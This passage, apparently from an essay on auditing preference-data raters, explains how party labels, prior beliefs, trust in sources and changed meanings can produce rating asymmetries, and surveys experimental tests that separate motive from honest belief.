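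Excludability assumes that prior belief and changed meaning have no effect on the asymmetry. If either has an effect, we can't tell from the asymmetry alone how much of it is due to motive. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the total asymmetry more precise.

### How an honest rater can produce an asymmetry

Prior belief can affect a judgment of quality even when the person judging has no motive to favor one conclusion. A thermometer that reads 70°C in a pot of boiling water is probably broken. The thermometer's quality doesn't depend on the water's temperature, but someone who knows roughly how hot the water is can use the reading to judge the thermometer. In 1993, Jonathan Koehler made a formal argument of this kind about scientific studies.

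Consider a rater who gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a higher minimum wage increases restaurant employment. She reads the method of a study and gives it a 0.5 chance of being sound. In her view, sound studies report the truth 90% of the time, and unsound studies report either result at random. If the study is sound, the probability that it supports her claim is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

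If it is unsound, the probability is 0.5. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, then gives

P(sound, if it supports the claim) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.60

P(sound, if it contradicts the claim) = (0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34.

She should therefore think the same method more likely to be sound when she agrees with the result, even if she doesn't care which result is true. If she converts these probabilities linearly to a seven-point scale, with 1 for certainly unsound and 7 for certainly sound, her scores are about 4.6 and 3.1. Her asymmetry of 1.5 is twice the average gap in the meta-analysis, under the same assumption about the spread of ratings. The inputs are invented, so the calculation can't show that prior belief caused the experimental results, but it shows that honest reasoning can produce gaps of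 that size.

The gap also reverses for raters on the other side. An opponent of higher minimum wages who gives the claim a probability of 0.2 should judge the supporting study sound with probability 0.34 and the contradicting study with probability 0.60. A panel of such supporters and opponents would have a large partisan gap and no common gap, as a panel of motivated raters would. Comparing the two sides can reveal that one version is better written, but it can't show whether the partisan gap comes from what raters already believe or from what they want to be true.

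Ditto et al. answer arguments of this type by pointing out that Bayes' theorem doesn't specify how to arrive at the likelihood ratio, the number by which people should multiply their prior odds. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If people set it by whether the evidence agrees with them, they will dismiss good evidence against their beliefs and never correct a mistake.

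Kahan, who led the handgun and protest experiments, makes the same point in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project. He concedes that weighing evidence by one's priors may be consistent with Bayes' theorem, but says people who do so will learn more slowly, or not at all if they use no other standard.

The rater in the example does not make this mistake. The table adds how strongly she should believe the claim after reading each version.

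| | Study supports the claim | Study contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the study is sound | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Probability that the claim is true (0.80 before reading) | 0.90 | 0.63 |

She trusts the contradicting study less, yet it still lowers her confidence considerably. Her likelihood ratio is about 2.3 in favour of the claim for one version and 2.3 against it for the other, so she gives both results equal weight. She calculates both ratios from the 0.5 chance of soundness she assigned before seeing the result. If she instead lowered that chance to 0.34 because the study contradicted her, and then calculated the ratio from 0.34, she would count her prior belief twice, and her confidence would fall only to 0.70. This double counting is the slow learning that Kahan describes.

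Ditto et al. and Kahan are right that prior belief shouldn't determine how far evidence changes a person's mind. But a rater who scores a study after reading its result is judging something else: how likely the study is to be sound, given everything she now knows. In a note to their meta-analysis, Ditto et al. say that a person's attitude to capital punishment should not rationally affect her rating of a study's methods, because the study's quality is independent of that attitude. That is true before she sees the result. Afterwards, her prior belief about whether executions deter murder can properly affect her rating, just as knowing the temperature at which water boils can affect how far she trusts a thermometer after seeing its reading in boiling water.

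Experience can have a similar effect. Kahan notes that people who have heard years of argument about the death penalty may give no weight to evidence they are shown because they have already evaluated it elsewhere. A rater who has read several critiques of minimum-wage studies may likewise give such a study a low score without examining it closely. Her score could be careless or well informed, but it need not reflect what she wants to be true.

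Accounting for prior beliefs can change how we interpret real data. *Reasoning about climate change* cites correlational work in which partisan bias no longer increased with cognitive sophistication once researchers controlled for beliefs about climate change. Instead, more reflective people gave more weight to their prior beliefs when evaluating new information. This result weakens the inference that reflective people were using their skill to defend their party, though it doesn't rule out motivated judgment.

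### Trusting different sources

Beliefs about who is reliable can also produce a gap. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe a person's belief as a best guess with some uncertainty around it. A new report moves the guess further if she finds the report credible. If both uncertainties follow the bell-shaped normal curve,

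new guess = old guess + w × (report − old guess), where w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σᵣ²).

Here σ₀ is her uncertainty about the old guess and σᵣ is her uncertainty about the report. Suppose a rater thinks a bill will save $10 million, with an uncertainty of $5 million, and a senator says it will save $30 million. If she trusts the senator enough to set σᵣ at $5 million too, w is 0.5 and her new guess is $20 million. If she is more doubtful and sets σᵣ at $10 million, w is 0.2 and her new guess is $14 million.

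If a Democrat and a Republican each trusted their own party's senators more, changing the senator's party label would shift their ratings in opposite directions. Each would rate a chatbot's answer repeating the $30 million figure as more accurate when the figure came from their own party's senator, even if both were trying only to get the number right.

Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change strengthened belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been protecting their existing view, or they may have sincerely distrusted climate scientists. Both explanations predict the same data, and they are hard to separate because people tend to find sources that share their beliefs credible.

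Distrust can also make an endorsement count against a policy. Druckman and McGrath cite an argument that a listener should do the opposite of what a knowledgeable speaker with opposing interests advises. A Democrat who sees Republican leaders this way could reasonably like a welfare bill less after learning that they support it. So the fact that Cohen's students liked a policy less when the other party backed it does not prove hostility.

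However, Druckman and McGrath do see a sign of a desired conclusion when a person's evaluation of evidence depends on their prior belief about the issue. The minimum-wage calculation counts against this test, because the rater's judgment of the study depended on her prior belief even though she had no preferred conclusion.

Trust can be sincere but mistaken. In the experiments in *Epistemic spillovers*, participants learned about other people's politics and how well they sorted shapes into "blaps" and other shapes, a task unrelated to politics. Participants preferred to hear from people who shared their politics and were more influenced by them. The analysis suggests this was because they falsely believed those people were better at the task. Similarly, a rater who gives her party's senators extra credit on a technical question may sincerely but wrongly believe they have earned it.

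### What a label adds to the text

A label can also change what a reader assumes about facts the text leaves out. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey examined this problem in a 2018 paper on survey experiments. When a survey describes an unnamed country as a democracy, respondents may also assume it is richer or more likely to be in Europe. A difference in their answers might then come from those assumptions rather than from democracy itself.

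The share-trading paragraph leaves out many details, including how strict the limit would be, whether it would cover senators' spouses, and whether the speaker trades shares herself. A rater may fill in these details differently for a Democratic and a Republican senator, and so in effect score two different proposals. Adding the details to both versions would reduce this effect, but no short paragraph can include everything a reader might wonder about.

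Readers can interpret the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. Psychologist Solomon Asch made this argument in 1948 about a sentence that praised an occasional "little rebellion". Readers approved of it more when they thought Thomas Jefferson had written it than when they thought Lenin had. Asch found that they took "rebellion" to mean vigorous political protest when they attributed the sentence to Jefferson, and violent revolution when they attributed it to Lenin. On his account, readers who scored the two versions differently were judging two different statements, so the gap did not come from applying a double standard or from extending their liking for Jefferson to his words.

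A plausible explanation for the Austrian coding results is that the party's name changed what the sentence meant. A "modern and objective immigration policy" could mean easier entry when the Greens propose it and stricter checks when the Freedom Party does. If the codebook tells coders to record the party's position, they are right to use the party's name to choose between these meanings. If it tells them to code only the sentence's wording, using the name is a mistake and they should choose "neutral or unclear".

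A single label can change both how raters interpret an item's words and what they assume about facts the item leaves out. An auditor can prevent much of the change in interpretation by choosing precise words. For example, "Members of Congress may not buy or sell shares in individual companies" leaves less room for interpretation than "limiting their trade". But even with precise wording, raters can still make assumptions about who wrote the bill and why.

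### Testing the reply

Ditto et al. claim to have made these explanations less plausible through close matching and questions about quality, but not to have ruled them out.

Close matching removes accidental differences in length or tone, but not the effect of prior belief. The rater in the calculation read the same method both times, so closer matching wouldn't change 0.60 or 0.34. Matching also can't make a label uninformative. Ditto et al. recognise this as a catch-22, because an experimenter has to change some information to change what people want to believe, and that information may itself change their judgment.

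Asking about quality helps more, but only if raters can judge quality from what they are shown. The next table repeats the calculation for raters who form different opinions of the method before they see the result. These raters still give the claim a probability of 0.8.

| Probability that the study is sound, before the result | If it supports the claim | If it contradicts the claim | Gap on a seven-point scale |
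|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.6 |

Prior belief has the most influence when the method leaves the reader unsure. A rater who sees that the minimum-wage study has no comparison state should give both versions similarly low scores. If she criticises the method in one version but scores the other version two points higher, prior belief is a poor justification for the gap. A rater who misses the flaw could more easily have an honest reason for scoring the versions differently. She may also miss it only in the version whose result she likes, simply because she has less reason to look for mistakes when she expects the result.

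The wording of the question can also affect ratings. The minimum-wage item asks how strong the evidence is that the wage increase caused the change in jobs. A rater who believes that higher wages help restaurants has a reason to attribute a fall in employment to something else, and she may rate how likely it is that the wage increase was responsible instead of how strong the evidence is. Asking "How well does this study rule out other causes?" would direct her to the study's method, which lacks a comparison state regardless of what she knows about the minimum wage.

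The defence based on quality ratings also applies to only part of the meta-analysis, because Ditto et al. counted support for a specific policy as an evaluation of it. In their reply, they concede that relying on a trusted party is a reasonable way to judge an unfamiliar policy. Some of the average for source swaps therefore comes from measures of policy support, which have an obvious explanation other than motivated judgment.

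Ditto et al. suggest that content swaps are less exposed to this problem, and they found a similar average gap for content swaps and source swaps. If trust in parties explained most of the source-swap effect, one might expect content swaps to have a smaller effect. But content swaps are more exposed to prior beliefs about the issue, so the two averages could be similar for different reasons.

Their best examples are judgments about particular acts. A person may expect the other party to use more dirty tricks, but that gives her little reason to judge an identical trick as worse when the other party uses it. The yard-sign experiment supports this argument, with a correlation of .194 in the meta-analysis. The protest experiment has a larger correlation, .366, but its two versions also differed in whom the protesters were confronting.

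Ditto et al. also point to an experiment on disputed ballots. They argue that prior beliefs can't justify accepting an ambiguous mark as a vote for one candidate but rejecting the same mark as a vote for another. The argument is persuasive, but the experiment's result is weak. Its correlation in their own meta-analysis is only .041 in a sample of 100 people, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

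### Which objections survive for each item

The honest explanations are stronger for some items than for others.

| Item | Honest explanation that remains | What a gap can show |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a policy under different party labels | Trust in the party, assumptions about missing details | Very little about motive |
| Quality of an argument under different party labels | Changed meaning, assumptions about missing details | That raters used more than the reasons in the text |
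| Seriousness of the same misdeed by either party | Assumptions about intent or past conduct | Fairly good evidence of favouritism if the act is fully described |
| Study with its result reversed | Prior belief about the claim | Little if quality is hard to judge, more if a decisive flaw is visible |
| Argument rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion | Prior beliefs about the claim and each premise | Little, unless both versions use the same premises |
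| Table with its headings exchanged | Surprise may make people check more carefully | A definite error in reading, but not its cause |

For valence-swap items, the main problem is the rater's prior belief about the issue. Changed meaning matters less, because the text states what has changed. The table of results is an exception, since each version has one correct reading whatever the rater believes. But misreading only the unwelcome version may still have an innocent cause, because people often check a surprising answer and accept an expected one, whether or not they care about the issue.

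Source-swap items keep the argument and its conclusion the same, so a rater's opinion of share trading can't by itself explain a gap between the two ratings. The gap could still come from trust in the speaker, missing facts or changed meaning. These matter least when the text is explicit and raters judge whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. For example, a senator's party has no bearing on whether insider knowledge creates a temptation to profit from it.

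No item in the table measures a rater's motive directly. The best ones make innocent explanations implausible, and added tests can better separate belief from desire. Even when a gap begins with a prior belief, a motive may have shaped that belief, because a person can acquire a belief through years of choosing agreeable sources. Ditto et al. consider this likely for opinions about tax policy, where most Democrats both expect a Republican plan to be bad and want to find it bad. A swap item can't show how a rater came to hold her belief, because it measures only how she uses it today.

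### When a belief-driven gap is still an error

A developer may not need to know the raters' motive. If the raters have instructions, the auditor can check whether rating the two versions differently violates them, which depends on what the instructions tell raters to judge.

In the share-trading item, raters score how well a paragraph makes its case. Suppose the guidelines require them to consider only the reasons in the paragraph. If a Democratic rater gives it 6 under a Democratic label and 4 under a Republican one, and the difference isn't noise, she has broken that rule. Her reason may have been loyalty, sincere distrust of Republicans or a guess about the missing details, but the rule excludes all of these. The auditor can report that the label wrongly affected her scores without claiming to know her motive.

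Such a rule can be sensible even when the excluded information is useful. A teacher who knew which pupil had written an exam essay could use the pupil's past marks to guess better about a doubtful answer. Schools that mark exams anonymously give up that information because they want the mark to reflect the essay. A developer has a further reason to exclude such information, because adding raters doesn't average out a belief that most of them share.

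The effect can be large even when every rater is honest. Suppose 70% of raters think a political claim has an 80% chance of being true, and the other 30% think it has a 20% chance. Each rater compares two responses that describe studies with identical methods and opposite results, and picks the one whose study she thinks is more likely to be sound. The response that supports the majority's belief wins 70% of the choices, which in the Bradley-Terry model is a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model would learn to score one political conclusion higher, although no rater had tried to promote it.

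Other instructions require raters to use their beliefs. When the task is to judge factual accuracy, a rater who knows that one version is false should score it lower, and requiring equal scores would favour raters who don't know this. Similarly, when a user asks whether a surprising study is likely to be right, a doctor rating the answers ought to be more sceptical of a small trial that contradicts everything known about a drug than of one that agrees with it. For these tasks, an asymmetry is an error only if the belief behind it is wrong or the rater gives it too much weight.

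Many preference tasks ask which response is better overall, which combines judgments of facts and reasoning. A rater could prefer one response for its accuracy, its reasoning or its tone, and a single choice doesn't reveal which. An auditor who wants to call an asymmetry an error should therefore ask for separate scores for whether the facts are correct and whether the conclusion follows from them. Raters can use prior knowledge when they score the facts. But a rater who gives matched versions different scores for reasoning has not followed the instructions, even if the belief behind the difference is sincere and correct.

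## Added tests that separate motive from prior belief

A developer who only wants raters to follow the guidelines can stop once a swap item shows an asymmetry in their scores. An auditor who wants to know why raters favour one side needs more than a plain swap item, because a rater with an honest prior belief and a rater who wants to help a party can give the same two scores. Researchers have added tests in which belief and motive should lead to different results, though none rules out every innocent explanation.

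### Showing the label before or after the text

The simplest added test varies whether the rater sees the label before or after the text. A rater who updates rationally should reach the same judgment in either order, because she ends up with the same information.

Suppose a rater gives a proposal a 50% chance of being good, or odds of 1 to 1. Her party's support doubles the odds, and a good argument against the proposal divides them by three. The odds end up at 2 to 3, a probability of 40%, regardless of whether she learns of the support or the argument first.

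Now suppose she wants her party to be right, and knowing its position makes her ignore opposing arguments half the time. If she sees the label first, she ends at 67% when she ignores the argument and at 40% when she doesn't, for an average of about 53%. If she sees the label last, she has already taken in the argument and ends at 40%. An endorsement from her own party therefore helps the proposal more when it comes first.

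*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports two online experiments that looked for this pattern. In the first, 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans considered six real state ballot propositions, such as a Colorado proposal for ranked-choice voting. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could show genuine endorsements from either side.

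Participants said how likely they would be to vote for a proposition. They then saw, in random order, a short argument for or against it and two supporters from one party with two opponents from the other. Afterward, they said again how likely they would be to vote for it.

Participants' final probability was 11.9 points higher when their own party supported a proposition and the other party opposed it than when the parties' positions were reversed. Reading a positive argument instead of a negative one added only 5.5 points. But party endorsements had no more influence when they came first. Motivated reading should produce a positive order effect, and the estimate was −0.8 points (95% interval about −2.6 to 1.0). A paid question about how many of the party's other supporters would vote for the proposition also gave a null result, as did tests of how well people remembered the arguments.

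The same experiment also produced asymmetries that someone running a plain audit might have reported as motivated judgment. Participants rated an argument about 10 points more persuasive, out of 100, when it fitted their initial view. Those who already knew the endorsement also gave higher ratings to arguments that agreed with their party. Little and Nunnari point out that people who sincerely trust their own views and their party's would do the same.

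The null result comes from propositions with no strong partisan reputation. Raters may read items about abortion or immigration differently, but real endorsements from both parties would be hard to find on those subjects, and most people would already know where the parties stand.

### When people have to argue a side

In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party information and gave people a different reason to prefer one conclusion. They assigned each of 1,500 participants to write arguments for or against three propositions, with a possible bonus for persuasiveness. Some learned their side before reading four short pieces of information about the proposition, and others learned it afterwards.

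Among people who learned their side late, those arguing for a proposition were 7.1 points more likely to vote for it than those arguing against (95% interval 5.4 to 8.9). Learning the side early added 4.7 points to this gap (2.2 to 7.2), bringing it to nearly 12.

Participants also reported their views after each piece of information, which helps show when the extra effect arose. Between the first piece and the fourth, people who knew they would argue in favour moved about 2 points towards the proposition relative to people who knew they would argue against it. Selective reading could therefore explain about half of the order effect, although the researchers had not specified this analysis in advance. Some of the rest may be because people who learned their side early shifted twice, once when they learned it and again when they wrote the argument.

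Most raters evaluate responses without arguing for either, so the endorsement experiment is closer to their work. If a project assigns raters to defend one response, or to write the best case for a policy before scoring answers about it, their work is more like the second experiment. Such a project could collect their scores before assigning them a side.

### The order test in a rating task

To apply the test to the share-trading item, the auditor needs four versions, with a Democratic or Republican label shown before or after the paragraph. If the label comes last, the rater reads the paragraph, clicks to continue, learns the senator's party and then gives her score. The auditor calculates

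order effect = asymmetry with the label first − asymmetry with the label last.

Suppose the asymmetry is 1.2 points with the label first and 0.8 with the label last. The 0.4-point order effect suggests that knowing the party changed how raters read the paragraph. The remaining 0.8 could come from trust in the party, assumptions about missing details or a motive that the test can't detect.

This test suits panels better than individuals, because a rater who saw the same paragraph four times would soon recognise it. The panel needs to be large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each comes from a different rater, an auditor needs about 440 ratings for an 80% chance of detecting an asymmetry of 0.4 points, and about 1,760 for the same chance of detecting an order effect of that size.

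An order effect can also arise without motivated reasoning. Rational readers reach the same judgment in either order, even when the label changes the text's meaning, but only if they can reinterpret the text after seeing the label. Real readers may have forgotten it by then. Little and Nunnari cite a 1972 experiment in which people remembered vague sentences about sorting things into groups better if they were told beforehand that the subject was laundry. A party label shown first could similarly help a rater make sense of a vague paragraph. Keeping the paragraph on the screen after the label appears lets the rater reread it, but a motivated rater could reread it selectively, which would shrink the order effect.

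Another possible cause is a general habit of defending whichever option is ahead. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (Russo, 2018) describes how people evaluate new evidence in favour of the option they currently prefer. A rater might honestly lean towards a proposal after seeing a trusted senator's name and then read the argument too kindly as a result. The auditor can check for this by running the same test with non-partisan sources, such as a consumer group with a good record and one with a poor record. If these source labels produce as large an order effect as the party labels, party loyalty isn't needed to explain the party result.

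The test could also miss motivated reading. People tend to remember the last thing they read, so a label might carry more weight when it comes last, which would lower the order effect. The non-partisan labels would help here too, because the same tendency should lower their order effect.

Finally, the test detects only motives that distort reading. A rater may read the paragraph fairly under both labels and then take off a point because she doesn't want to reward a Republican. She takes off the same point whether she learned the party early or late, so her order effect is zero. An absence of order effects therefore suggests that raters read fairly, but their scores may still be biased.

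### A motive that looks exactly like a belief

Comparing how people respond to information cannot reveal some motives. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) shows this for a standard type of model in which people want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. For every person with such a motive, there is a purely rational person with a different prior belief who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence.

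A simplified case shows why. Let m be the factor by which a person's wishes multiply the odds of a claim. Then

final odds = m × prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the strength of the new evidence. A rater whose evidence so far justifies a probability of 50%, but whose wishes double the odds, behaves as if she had started at 67%. A colleague with no wishes in the matter, whose evidence justifies 67%, will agree with her after every study they both read. Asking the motivated rater for her prior belief doesn't expose her, since 67% is what she believes.

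The order test avoids the result only by assuming a different kind of motive, one that affects which pieces of evidence people accept. Little and Nunnari draw on Little's 2025 article, *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating*, for this model. In it, a person has to know which side the evidence helps before she can filter it, so order matters. If a motive only shifts the starting point, order makes no difference.

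Little and Nunnari consider a motive less harmful in the long run if it only shifts a person's prior, because people with different priors converge as they see more evidence. That convergence does little to help a developer, who uses a rater's score whether or not the rater would later have changed her mind.

### Signals with a known error rate

Another approach replaces ordinary text with a message whose reliability everyone knows. The experimenter can then calculate what a rational person should believe and compare it with what participants say they believe. Political scientist Seth Hill used this kind of design in 2017, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand adapted it in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020).

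In their first study, 501 Americans rated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. Half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. After each rating, participants saw a signal, TRUE or FALSE, that they knew was right two times in three. Later, they rated every statement again.

A signal that is right two times in three is twice as likely to read TRUE when the statement is true as when it is false. A rational person therefore doubles her odds after TRUE and halves them after FALSE. Someone who began at 60%, or odds of 1.5, should move to 75% after TRUE or 43% after FALSE. The person doesn't have to decide how much to trust a senator, and a one-word signal leaves little to interpret.

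Tappin and colleagues used the benchmark to test whether more analytical people are more politically biased, as Kahan's work on numeracy had suggested. They found little evidence of this, and more analytical people ended up closer to the rational answer.

This comparison needs care because people often respond too weakly to all evidence. The table shows where someone ends up if she starts out 80% confident in a claim she likes and shifts her log odds only half as far as she should, whatever the evidence.

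| Signal | Rational answer | Her answer | Shortfall in points | Shortfall in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE (congenial) | 89% | 85% | 4 | 0.35 |
| FALSE (uncongenial) | 67% | 74% | 7 | 0.35 |

She discounts both signals equally in log odds, although she seems more resistant to unwelcome news when her changes in belief are measured in percentage points. An auditor should therefore compare the changes in log odds.

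Weak responses also make a motive harder to detect. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020; journal version 2024) reviews experiments that gave people partly informative good and bad news. People responded more to good news in three experiments but not in five others. Thaler argues that such designs lack statistical power because ordinary mistakes in updating can outweigh the effect of motive.

Another drawback for an auditor is that these experiments measure beliefs, which can change even when people rate the evidence harshly. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee rated research linking coffee to a disease poorly, yet considerably raised their estimates of their own risk of getting it.

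### A message that should change nothing

Thaler avoids the problem of weak responses by using messages from which a rational person learns nothing about the source. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on nine politically charged topics, such as crime and gun laws. For each question, participants gave the median of their beliefs, the number they thought equally likely to be above or below the truth.

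A message then told her that the true answer was above her number, or that it was below. It came either from True News, which was always right, or from Fake News, which was always wrong. She wasn't told which source had sent it, and had to estimate the probability that it was True News.

If p is the probability of True News before the message and q is the probability she gives to the truth being above her number, then after a message that says "above",

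P(True News) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Because she chose her median, q equals ½, and the formula reduces to p whether the message says "above" or "below". Neither message should affect her trust. If she had picked a number she thought was probably too low, "above" would rightly have seemed more credible, which is how prior belief confounds the results of an ordinary swap item.

Participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6 points, 95% interval about 7.8 to 10.2). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics was between the levels for messages that suited participants' party and messages that didn't. A preregistered replication a year later gave similar results.

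Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. A rater who did the same with chatbot responses would prefer the wrong answer.

The test relies on people reporting their median accurately. If True News and Fake News are equally likely, an honest participant who gave the side her party prefers a probability of 54.5% instead of 50% would show a 9-point gap. That is a small error for someone who isn't used to thinking about medians. Thaler examined whether misreported medians could explain the results and concluded that this was unlikely. He also considered people who thought Fake News sent random messages instead of false ones, and for them the rational answer is still no change.

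An auditor could build a similar item. A rater estimates how much restaurant employment changed in a real state after it raised the minimum wage, choosing a number she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. She then reads a chatbot's claim that the true figure is higher than her estimate, knowing that the chatbot is either always right or always wrong on such questions, and rates how likely the claim is to be correct. Other raters read that the figure is lower than their estimates. Because raters consider both directions equally likely, supporters of higher minimum wages have no obvious honest reason to trust "higher" more than "lower".

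Such an item looks nothing like ordinary rating work, so raters will notice it. It also measures whether a motive affects trust in one stylised setting, which is weak evidence of how much a party label changes the score of a 300-word response. Little's result implies that the item would not detect a motive that had already shifted the rater's median.

The gap that Thaler found is compatible with the null result for party endorsements if loyalty affects judgment mainly on familiar partisan questions, though neither experiment tested that explanation. Thaler used topics on which partisans already had a preferred answer, while the endorsement experiment used ballot propositions chosen because partisans did not have one. His participants also judged whether a source was telling the truth, while those in the endorsement experiment judged a policy.

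### Measuring prior beliefs

Auditors can keep ordinary swap items and ask raters separately what they believe. Two raters might hold the same belief about the minimum wage, but one might badly want the policy to succeed. If the swap changes their ratings differently, that difference is harder to attribute to belief.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto that followed this plan. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of an invented study, with its results either visible or hidden. Both belief and desire contributed to biased judgments.

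A rater who first scores the pretest version of the minimum-wage item, which hides the result, tells the auditor how sound she considers the method on its own. An auditor who also asks her how likely it is that higher minimum wages increase restaurant employment can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the asymmetry that an honest rater with her beliefs would show. That asymmetry was about 1.5 points for the rater in the earlier calculation, who gave the claim a probability of 0.8 and the method a 0.5 chance of being sound. If her actual asymmetry were 3 points, her stated beliefs would leave about 1.5 points unexplained.

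This benchmark is sensitive to small errors. If her true belief were 0.9 and she reported 0.8, the honest asymmetry would be 2.1 points. The calculation also assumes that sound studies are right 90% of the time, and she might disagree. An auditor should therefore calculate a range of honest asymmetries and treat a rater's gap as unexplained only if it falls well outside that range.

Most studies adjust for belief statistically, with a regression that predicts ratings from both belief and desire. If belief is measured noisily, this method can produce a false sign of motive. Suppose that belief alone determines raters' asymmetries, that belief and desire have a correlation of 0.7, and that 30% of the variation in answers to the belief question is noise. The regression will then show an effect of desire about a third as large as the true effect of belief, even though desire has no effect. This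 happens because desire carries information about raters' beliefs that the noisy measure misses. Asking several questions about the same belief reduces the problem. If only 10% of the variation were noise, the false effect would fall to about an eighth of the true effect of belief.

Adjusting for a rater's belief can also remove part of the effect of a real motive, since she may believe a policy works because she wants it to. Hutmacher and colleagues raise this objection to measuring belief and desire separately, and add that people may also want something to be true because they sincerely believe it.

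The result is easier to interpret when the effect of party disappears after adjustment for prior belief. *Reasoning about climate change* argues that such an effect provides no positive evidence of a political motive, because people who were only trying to be accurate could have produced it. If the effect remains, the auditor has to ask how well the questions measured belief.

A stronger design changes the motive itself. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that only experiments of this kind can separate motive from prior belief, and that earlier ones have not done so cleanly. Randomly assigning people to argue a side does change what they want, but wanting to win an argument isn't the same as being loyal to a party.

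### Paying for accuracy

A bonus for correct answers can also change a rater's motive. An auditor would offer one to a random half of the panel and compare the two halves' asymmetries. The bonus shouldn't change the asymmetry of an honest rater who is already doing her best. If the average asymmetry is 0.8 without the bonus and 0.5 with it, the difference of 0.3 probably didn't come from firm, honest beliefs.

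Hutmacher and colleagues cite several experiments in which incentives or reminders to be accurate reduced motivated reasoning to some degree. The asymmetry that remains could reflect either honest belief or motivated reasoning so effective that the rater believes her own justification and would bet on it.

The part of the gap that disappears when raters are offered a bonus is also open to dispute, because they may read more carefully when money is at stake. The bonus could then remove a gap that arose only because raters checked surprising answers more closely than expected ones. Tappin and McKay's finding that effort alone did not reduce the influence of party labels makes this less likely for source swaps. For valence swaps, the auditor can add non-political items with surprising and unsurprising results. If the bonus also closes the gap on those items, carelessness is enough to explain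 the effect.

A bonus also requires a correct answer, which exists for tables of results and factual claims but not for the quality of an argument. For arguments, the auditor could pay raters to predict the average score that an outside group, with equal numbers from each party, gave the paragraph without a label. The label has no bearing on that score, so a rater who lets it affect her prediction earns less. Paying raters to agree with each other would be a mistake, because it would reward whoever shares the panel's dominant political leaning.

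In their endorsement experiment, Little and Nunnari paid participants to estimate how many of their party's supporters would back a proposition. A party's endorsement is good evidence about that, so payment gave participants no reason to ignore it. In the experiment on arguing, the effects on a paid question about other people's votes were about half as large as the effects on participants' own support, and still statistically significant. But the two questions were about different things, so payment may not explain the difference.

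### Asking what the source meant

None of these additions directly addresses the possibility that a label changes how raters interpret the text. To check for this, an auditor can ask raters how they understood the share-trading paragraph before they score it, for example whether they think the senator wants a complete ban on trading shares or a modest limit.

Suppose Democratic raters give the paragraph 5.5 on average when they think it proposes a ban and 4.0 when they think it proposes a modest limit, whoever the speaker is. If 80% assume a ban under the Democratic label and 40% under the Republican one, the average scores are 5.2 and 4.6. The asymmetry of 0.6 arises entirely because more raters assume a ban under the Democratic label, and it disappears when the auditor compares raters who read the paragraph the same way.

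Little and Nunnari also asked people to estimate what share of a proposition's endorsers were Democrats. People who had seen two Democratic supporters estimated about 70%, roughly 30 points higher than people who had seen two Republican supporters, so they evidently generalized from two names to the endorsers as a whole. Democrats who already liked a proposition gave estimates about 20 points higher than other Democrats did, so a rater's answer to a question about the source can reflect their own opinion as well as the label.

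The main weakness of asking raters about meaning is that partisanship may influence their answers. A partisan may choose the less charitable reading because the speaker belongs to the other party, and comparing only raters who chose the same reading would then hide her motive. She may also choose a reading to justify a score she has already decided on. Asking about meaning before she gives a score keeps her from fitting her answer to that score afterward, but she can still fit it to the score she plans to give.

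It is safer to fix the meaning for a random half of the raters by adding a sentence to the paragraph, such as "The senator's bill would ban members and their spouses from owning shares in individual companies." The other half read the original. If the added sentence reduces the asymmetry from 0.8 to 0.3, missing details probably accounted for much of the gap. The sentence might also make the senator's position more familiar or more extreme, so a pretest should check that readers still find both labels believable.

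### Which tests to combine

For source swaps, the order test and the extra sentence work well together because both use the original paragraph and need no questions about politics. For valence swaps, hiding the result and measuring beliefs both address the most serious rival explanation. Thaler's design gives the cleanest evidence that a motive exists, but an auditor would have to combine it with ordinary swap items to learn whether the motive affects preference data. The table shows how strongly a positive result on each test counts against the main innocent explanations.

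| Test and positive result | Prior belief about the issue | Trust in the source | Changed meaning | Other explanations, and motives the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label has more effect when it comes first | Excluded for a rational reader | Excluded for a rational reader | Excluded only if raters can reinterpret the text | Habit of defending the leading option; misses motives that act at scoring |
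| Beliefs move too far after congenial signals of known accuracy, or too little after uncongenial ones | Excluded if raters report it accurately | Excluded if raters accept the stated accuracy | Largely excluded | Weak response to all evidence; misses bias in quality ratings |
| More trust in congenial messages about the rater's own median | Excluded if the median is accurate | Excluded if raters understand the two sources | Largely excluded | Misreported medians; misses motives that had already shifted the median |
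| Asymmetry remains after adjusting for measured belief | Partly excluded | Not excluded unless also measured | Not excluded | Noise in the belief measure; misses motives that shaped the belief |
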